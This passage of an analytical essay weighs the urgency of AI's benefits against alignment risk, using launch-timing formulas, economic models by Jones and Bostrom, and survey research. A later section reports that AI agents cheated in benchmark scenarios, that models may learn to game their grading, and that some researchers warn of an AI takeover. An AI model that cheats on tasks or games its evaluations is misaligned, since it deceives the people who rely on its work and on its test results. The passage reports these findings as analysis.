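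Belief in AI's necessity is easier to distinguish from commercial interest when the two would lead a company to act differently. A company that thought society urgently needed AI, and did not mind who provided it, would have reason to share its best methods with its competitors. Some companies do release models for anyone to use and modify, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep the inner workings of their strongest models secret. They may do so to protect their profits or because they fear that criminals or hostile governments would misuse the technology, so their secrecy does not show whether they are acting from belief or commercial interest.

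## How the belief affects how much alignment risk people accept

People who think society urgently needs AI have a reason to accept more alignment risk even when no rival is close behind, because they think waiting is dangerous too. Suppose that launching advanced AI now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that ten more years of safety work would cut this to 4%. In the meantime, society faces a yearly risk *h* of some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Assume that AI would end that risk if it worked safely. Society's chance of survival is then 0.90 if it launches now and

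0.96 × (1 − *h*)¹⁰

if it waits. When *h* is 0.2%, waiting gives a 94% chance and is the better choice. When *h* is 2%, waiting gives only 78%, so launching is better. The two options are equal when *h* is about 0.64%.

People who believe the ingenuity gap is severe would use a high *h*, because unsolved problems can make a catastrophe more likely. Whether they think only AI can help also matters, because other solutions could make waiting the better choice. If *h* is 1%, launching is better than waiting (90% against 87%), but if ordinary reforms could quickly halve *h* to 0.5%, waiting would give 91%.

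A society can also have a large ingenuity gap and a low *h*. A country with rising debt, slow permits and failing hospitals can miss Homer-Dixon's constant-satisfaction benchmark without being close to destruction. Anyone who uses the gap to justify a dangerous launch has to show that the gap could lead to something about as bad as an AI catastrophe.

### Changing the assumptions

If launching now carries a risk *p*, and launching after *T* years carries a risk *q*, the options are equal when

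*h* = 1 − [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)]^(1/*T*).

Waiting is better below this value, and launching is better above it.

| Case | AI risk now | AI risk after waiting | Wait | Break-even *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 4% | 10 years | 0.64% |
| Safety work achieves little | 10% | 8% | 10 years | 0.22% |
| Safety work achieves a lot | 10% | 1% | 10 years | 0.95% |
| Safety work is fast | 10% | 4% | 2 years | 3.2% |
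| AI is fairly safe already | 2% | 0.8% | 10 years | 0.12% |
| AI is very dangerous | 30% | 12% | 10 years | 2.3% |
| AI is very dangerous and safety work is slow | 30% | 24% | 10 years | 0.82% |

The speed of safety work matters most here. Two people who agree about the state of the world can still disagree about launching because one expects researchers to make AI safe in two years and the other in ten.

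Society can also choose a date in between. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) studies a similar trade-off, in which waiting is better as long as another year of safety work removes more danger than another year of exposure to other risks adds. Suppose AI risk falls by just under 9% of its current level each year, from 10% now to 4% in ten years, and keeps falling at that rate. At the break-even *h* of 0.64%, launching after four and a half years is slightly better than launching either now or after ten years. At 0.2%, the best delay is about 17 years. Launching immediately is best only if *h* is above about 1%.

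Binder was surprised at how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Binder also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger, presumably because some of these people would respond by launching AI sooner.

### How dangerous the world is without AI

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad cites several estimates of the danger this century. The last column of the table shows each one converted to a constant yearly risk.

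| Source | Estimate for the period to 2100 | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord (2020) | 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe | 0.23% |
| Participants at an Oxford conference (2008) | 19% chance of human extinction (median) | 0.23% |
| Martin Rees (2003) | 50% chance that civilization collapses | 0.71% |

Only Rees's estimate is above 0.64%, and it covers a collapse, from which people might recover. Ord's figure also includes the danger from AI itself, which does not belong in *h*. These estimates are educated guesses, and the world may have become more dangerous since they were made. But someone who accepts Ord's figure and the original example should wait.

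### Whether AI would end the other dangers

The calculation assumes that safe AI would remove every other danger. If it removed only half of the yearly risk, the break-even *h* would rise from 0.64% to about 1.3%. If it removed a fifth, the figure would be 3.1%. If it removed none, waiting would always be better, and the case for waiting would be even stronger if AI created new dangers.

Slow institutions alone do not change the break-even *h*. If society needed five years to put AI's solutions into effect, it would face five more dangerous years whether it launched AI now or later. But if it used the ten-year wait to prepare and cut those five years to two, the break-even *h* would rise to about 0.9%.

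*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the best argument that danger can fall as technology advances. In its first model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. For example, if society spent 50 years at levels with a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of catastrophe over that period would be 22%. Passing through the same levels in 25 years would cut it to 12%. If progress stopped at a dangerous level, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

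Their second model adds policy, which lets people give up some consumption to reduce the danger that new technology creates. As people grow richer, they lose less by giving up a little consumption and have more to protect, so they spend more on safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people grow richer, the yearly risk rises at first and then falls toward zero. In one simulation, the present risk is 0.1% a year and civilization has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

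That gain is small compared with the six percentage points that ten years of safety work saves in the original example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are also describing faster progress in technology as a whole, which would make safety technology arrive sooner too. They distinguish the danger of living with a technology from the danger of introducing it, and find that faster progress has an ambiguous effect on the second. The danger from an AI launch is mainly of the second kind. The abstract of their 2025 version says the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high." Their analysis is a good argument against stopping technology permanently, but a much weaker one against delaying a particularly risky launch.

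Thorstad doubts that risk will fall sharply once a dangerous period ends. He criticized an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, for treating consumption as the source of danger, when the people most worried about extinction blame technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. He also notes that safety technology can be dangerous, since equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one toward it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers his criticism because it makes risk depend on technology.

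Another of Thorstad's objections still applies. The model assumes that a planner chooses the best policy, but safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others provide it. He also doubts that growing wisdom or settlements in space will make humanity safe soon enough. A few colonists on Mars, he points out, would be unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that controlled all life on Earth. He deliberately leaves aside the argument that AI itself would end the dangerous period, so he does not refute the assumption in the timing calculation, but the people who make that assumption still have to defend it.

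### What faster growth is worth

The timing calculation counts only survival, but people also want AI for its benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by Charles Jones, who also worked with Bloom on the study of research productivity, weighs economic growth against the chance of extinction. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He estimates that Americans now value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. That ratio rises as they get richer, and in this model they should stop using the AI once the ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

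How soon this happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all in either case.

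In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at launch, as in the timing calculation. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| *γ* | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
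| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because people who already have a great deal gain little from more. Longer lives justify far more risk, because people would be trading one chance of dying for another. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mainly on medicine, where trials and approvals can delay new treatments for years.

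Jones assumes that the economy would do well without AI, so his model can also show what happens when someone does not believe that. For *γ* = 2, his formula values the future, without changes in the death rate, at

350 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + *g*),

where *g* is the growth rate. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the value without AI divided by the value with it. The next table keeps growth with AI at 10% and changes what people expect without AI.

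| Expected growth without AI | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 7.3% |
| 0% | 12% |
| −1% | 27% |

Someone who expects 2% growth without AI should reject a 10% chance of catastrophe, while someone who expects stagnation should accept it. Believing in a gap can therefore reverse the decision even if *h* is zero. But the evidence on research productivity suggests growth would slow gradually, which would put the acceptable risk between 5% and 12%. A lasting decline of 1% a year is a much more pessimistic forecast than a gradual slowdown.

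These cutoffs also assume that society must launch now or never. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work is still lowering the risk. Houlden (2024) adds pauses to the analysis in *'The AI Dilemma'*. After a 2025 correction to the code, the results showed that some pauses are worthwhile after all.

### People alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

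His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, as if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises life expectancy if the chance *x* of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI extended life by only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Both limits compare launching immediately with never launching, so they do not show that such risks are acceptable when safer options exist.

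Bostrom then lets people wait for safety work. If the initial AI risk is *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay in years is

(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400). If the result is negative, people should launch at once. With the original example's rate of safety progress, that happens whenever the initial risk is below about 21%.

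So under Bostrom's model, launching at a 10% risk is better than waiting, even when *h* is so low that waiting would be safer for humanity as a whole, because the model now includes ordinary deaths during the delay. With a death rate of 2.5% a year, an average person has only about a 75% chance of surviving both the ten-year wait and the later launch, compared with 90% if society launches now. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 94% if *h* is 0.2%.

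The tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds assumptions. In these cases, safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
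| Life after AI is also twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life also adds less value | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good after developers have built superintelligent AI but before they fully deploy it, because researchers could then study the actual system. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety work to go quickly at first and then slow down, so the best pause is often a few months or years. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as countries cheating or research moving to the military.

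He also points out that people have different interests in the timing. Old and sick people have little time to wait, and poor people may have more to gain from a better life. Young and comfortable people have more to lose from an early launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally favors launching sooner.

In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says, however, that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. They leave out future generations, and they assume that AI's medical benefits would arrive as soon as AI does. People also care about things besides the length and quality of their own lives, including what happens to their children.

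### Future generations

Counting future generations usually makes waiting look better. If humanity could last a million years, a ten-year delay would take up 0.001% of that time. Cutting the AI risk from 10% to 4% would raise humanity's chance of having that future by about 7%. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, from this point of view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. People die during the delay, but humanity continues, so the main danger of waiting is *h*.

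In Jones's model, when AI brings infinite consumption and *γ* is 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because an enormous number of future people would live longer. The 91% figure compares launching AI now with never having it. If society can wait ten years and launch more safely, nearly all of those future people still get the longer lives, so that benefit no longer justifies accepting a 91% risk.

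In Thorstad's model, if each century has the same value and carries the same risk *r* of extinction, the expected future is worth (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* centuries. That is nearly a thousand centuries at a risk of 0.1% per century but only four at 20%. Anyone who thinks the world will always be very dangerous therefore has less reason to sacrifice present benefits for the distant future. Someone who thinks AI will end the danger and open the way to a very long future should want society to take more trouble to avoid an AI catastrophe, because it would destroy far more.

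### How well alignment works now

The 10% and 4% in the timing calculation are invented, and no test of today's models can supply real figures. Tests do show that models still misbehave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
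| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating on a task is very different from trying to take over the world, so these percentages don't measure the likelihood of catastrophe. But even a low rate of cheating matters when companies run thousands of agents. If runs are independent, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs.

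Researchers have made some progress on the causes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehavior on a rather different test to about zero. Training on cases similar to the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

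If training does not carry over to new situations, launching now is more dangerous, which favors waiting. But that failure also suggests that safety work may be slow, which makes waiting less useful. In the earlier table, an AI risk that falls only from 30% to 24% still favors waiting unless *h* is above 0.82%. Slow progress is therefore a weak reason to launch a system that is very dangerous to begin with.

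Some researchers think the danger is great. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to Forbes Australia (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Gray Swan's results are consistent with models gaming the grading, but they cannot show how likely a takeover is. If Christiano is right about the timing, society will not get ten more years of safety work unless it deliberately slows AI development.

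### Whether the risk is a roll of the dice

One objection to all these models is that they treat the risk as fixed, when it depends on how people build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as "a set of grim cosmic dice". He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their AI models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

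Gray Swan's results give him some support, since models released within months of one another cheat at very different rates. His argument also removes an excuse for accepting a high risk. If better safeguards would cut the risk of launching now from 10% to 2%, somebody who thinks society urgently needs AI should insist on them, because launching without them would add eight percentage points of risk with no benefit.

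The reply is that the timing calculation also works when the risk can change. Delay is one of the choices that change it, and Amodei himself wants companies to slow down. A careful company also can't control what other developers do. If four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 13.5%, assuming the chances are independent. Competition gives each developer a reason to cut corners, as in the race model.

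Amodei has several answers to the problem of careless rivals. He thinks well-built AI can help defend against badly built AI. He also describes a "Race to the Top," in which other companies copy good safety practices because those practices attract employees and customers. When people choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that employees and customers can see, but it is his own account of his company's influence. He concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

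He now wants a law to cover the outside testing, company-based evaluators and pacing he had already called for, along with risk assessments and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has begun working with company-based evaluators. In the essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

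### Whether a society with a gap can govern AI

The other objection is that a severe ingenuity gap would make AI more dangerous as well as more useful. Making AI safe takes laws, inspections and agreements between rivals, all of which require social ingenuity. A society that lacks the social ingenuity to manage its water or its debt will probably struggle to manage AI too. Legislatures are already having trouble keeping up with AI. Anyone who raises *h* because they believe in the gap should therefore also raise their estimate of AI risk.

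If *h* is 1%, launching is better in the original example. But if weak institutions double the AI risk, to 20% now and 8% after ten years, society has an 80% chance of survival if it launches and an 83% chance if it waits. The gap lowers the chance of survival in both cases, but it lowers it more for launching.

A defender of launching can reply that weak institutions would waste the ten years. If the AI risk fell only from 20% to 18%, waiting would give 74%, and launching would again be the better choice. Much safety work is also technical, and a few companies can do it without better government across society. If AI improved government, delaying AI would also delay that improvement.

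But a society that wastes ten years of safety work may also be bad at using what AI invents. If safe AI removed only a fifth of the other dangers, the two options in this last example would be almost equal. A good case for launching early therefore has to show that institutions are too weak to use the extra time but strong enough to put AI's solutions into effect. That is possible if, for example, a single company could deploy the solutions without much government help, but it is hard to defend for climate change or war, which nobody can solve without cooperation.

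### What surveys show

People tend to accept more risk from things they find more beneficial. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The respondents thought most of the existing risks were too high, but they would tolerate higher risks from the items they considered more beneficial. The sample was small, and the results are not direct evidence about AI.

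Expected benefits can also change how large a risk seems. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000), people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had high benefits tended to judge its risks lower, although they had learned nothing new about them. If belief in AI's necessity has the same effect, people who hold it may underestimate alignment risk as well as accept more of it.

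AI researchers often expect great benefits from AI and also take its dangers seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. But the survey did not measure how much risk they would accept in return for the benefits.

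None of these surveys isolates the belief that AI is necessary, so how much it affects the risk people accept is unknown. A survey could measure this effect by describing the same AI benefits and the same chance of catastrophe to two groups, telling only one group that other solutions were available, and asking both whether to launch the AI.
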